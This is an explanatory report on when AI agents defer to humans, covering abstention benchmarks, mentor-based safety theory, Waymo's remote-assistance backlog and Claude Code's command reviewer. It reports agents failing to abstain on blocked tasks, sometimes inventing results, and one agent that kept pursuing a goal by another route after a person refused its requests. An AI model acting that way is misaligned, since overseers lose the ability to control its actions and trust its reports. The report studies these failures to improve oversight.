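On 64 blocked terminal tasks, the agent identified the problem in 54 (84.4%) but responded fully correctly in only 26 (40.6%), meaning it formally abandoned the task for the right reason without inventing a result. In some of the other 28 tasks where it identified the problem, it may have stopped but stated its reason poorly, so the gap does not measure exactly how often the agent knowingly carried on. Still, a detector's accuracy can greatly overstate how often the agent will defer.

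The researchers then left the model unchanged and searched for better prompts, control flow and stopping rules around it. Selecting only for correct abstention raised the abstention score from 45.3% to 93.8% on the terminal tasks used for the search. On new retail tasks, a version selected the same way still abstained correctly on 25.0% of blocked tasks, with no improvement, and its success on feasible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A version selected for completing feasible tasks as well kept its success at 59.4% but abstained correctly on only 31.3% of blocked tasks.

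Traps were the hardest kind. Under a looser score that ignored the stated reason, this second version abstained correctly on 44% of terminal traps and 24% of retail traps in the search set, compared with at least 65% on the other kinds. Every version scored zero on eleven new retail traps. Such cases may be common, because in *AgentAbstain* the blocker appears only after work has begun in 97 of the 263 task pairs.

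Asking the agent to reconsider is an easier alternative to asking a person. In the retail tasks, one neutral challenge corrected 57.9% of the agent's wrong judgments about feasibility and reversed 2.5% of its correct ones. In the terminal tasks, the same challenge corrected none of the runs in which the agent had failed to abstain.

### A mentor and irreversible mistakes

The theoretical case for deferral is strongest when an agent cannot afford to learn by trial and error. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let μₜ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding it throughout T steps is then the product

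μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Even if each step is 99.99% safe, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely is only about 37%. The agent can consult a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The aim is for the agent to become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

If the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor shrinks toward zero, the agent is, in general, almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action. Asking in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

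Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, or 1 in 40,000 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps, it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong on about 450,000 steps, which leaves it roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Asking occasionally therefore gives little protection if each answer applies to a single narrow case.

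The positive result requires more structure. The agent learns to predict the mentor's choices and, for each new situation, finds the most similar earlier one in which the mentor took the predicted action. If that situation is too far away, it asks. It also asks at random from time to time. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total chance of causing a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided then approaches zero, under these assumptions:

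- The mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.
- An action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the situations.
- The agent can measure that distance.

The guarantee is also useful only if the mentor is almost always safe. Under the second assumption, if L is 0.1 and the two situations are 0.05 apart, copying the mentor's earlier action adds at most 0.5 percentage points of risk. Plaut and colleagues, in their later work on irreversible mistakes, give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. The proof assumes a distance measure, which is in effect a novelty detector, the component that worked least reliably in the experiments on robots and games.

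The worst-case number of questions also grows quickly with the number of coordinates, n, that describe a situation. In the later paper, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Leaving out constants, this gives 10% after a million steps with two coordinates but 72% with 20. Real situations may be far more regular than the worst case, but the proof guarantees little for a robot that works from camera images.

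*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) avoids the distance measure by giving the agent beliefs that cover a very wide range of possible environments. The agent can't rule out that an unprecedented event will bring the worst possible reward from then on, so when one occurs, it lowers its estimate of its future reward and hands control to a mentor. It defers for safety only a fixed number of times, however long it runs. The agent is idealized and weighs every environment in a vast class, so the theory doesn't provide a detector that anyone could install on a robot.

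### Delay and stopping midway

In all of this theory, the mentor answers at once. In practice, answers can be delayed when many agents ask at the same time, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for remote confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

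A daily average doesn't show this risk. Suppose operators can answer 100 requests an hour and usually receive 60. If an outage raises demand to 300 an hour, the backlog grows by 200 an hour, and after half an hour a new request waits an hour for its answer. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), attributed the disruption to the company's inability to help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service earlier.

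Waiting also has consequences. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so operators might have to free particular cars first. A robot arm that stops while holding a full pan creates a similar problem. The cost of asking, c in the abstention rule, therefore depends on when the agent asks, and may be much higher halfway through a task than before it starts.

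Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit. If a person rejects a goal, the agent should drop the goal as well as the action it asked about.

### Grouping questions and grading responses

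Batching, or answering related questions together, would reduce the workload and the delay. After the outage, Waymo began giving its whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that each car needs less confirmation. Similarly, if 200 of the 585 daily flags concerned a new type of shelf, one person could examine it and answer for all of them. A wrong answer would affect all 200 goals, so it would make sense to spend more time on the shared question than on any single flag.

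How an agent responds can also depend on what is at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, does this. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. In Anthropic's usage data, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If the same share held for robots, a robot that asked only about those actions would ask 80 questions in 10,000 actions.

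Claude Code's automated reviewer works similarly. When it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. People then review the most troublesome sessions, though in Anthropic's test they caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

Reviewers may do better under different working conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, choosing reviewers with the right expertise and monitoring for careless approvals. An engineer could check whether such changes work by planting a few known bad ones among the flagged goals and counting how many the reviewers stop, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

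Answers can also become training data, so a person doesn't have to answer the same question twice. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, each answer adds a known situation, and the agent asks less as these accumulate. If the fleet's 90 flagged unfamiliar goals were of only 15 kinds, 15 good demonstrations might remove most of them from the next day's list. But the agent has to generalize correctly from each answer, and retraining on a few corrections could change how it handles other goals.

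None of this helps with the 10 unfamiliar goals that the detector misses each day, since nobody is asked about them. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues asks some questions at random, which suggests a partial remedy of reviewing some unflagged goals too. There are 9,415 unflagged goals a day, so a random check of 100 would include one of the 10 missed goals on only about one day in ten. Checking 1,000 would find about one a day but nearly triple the reviewers' workload.
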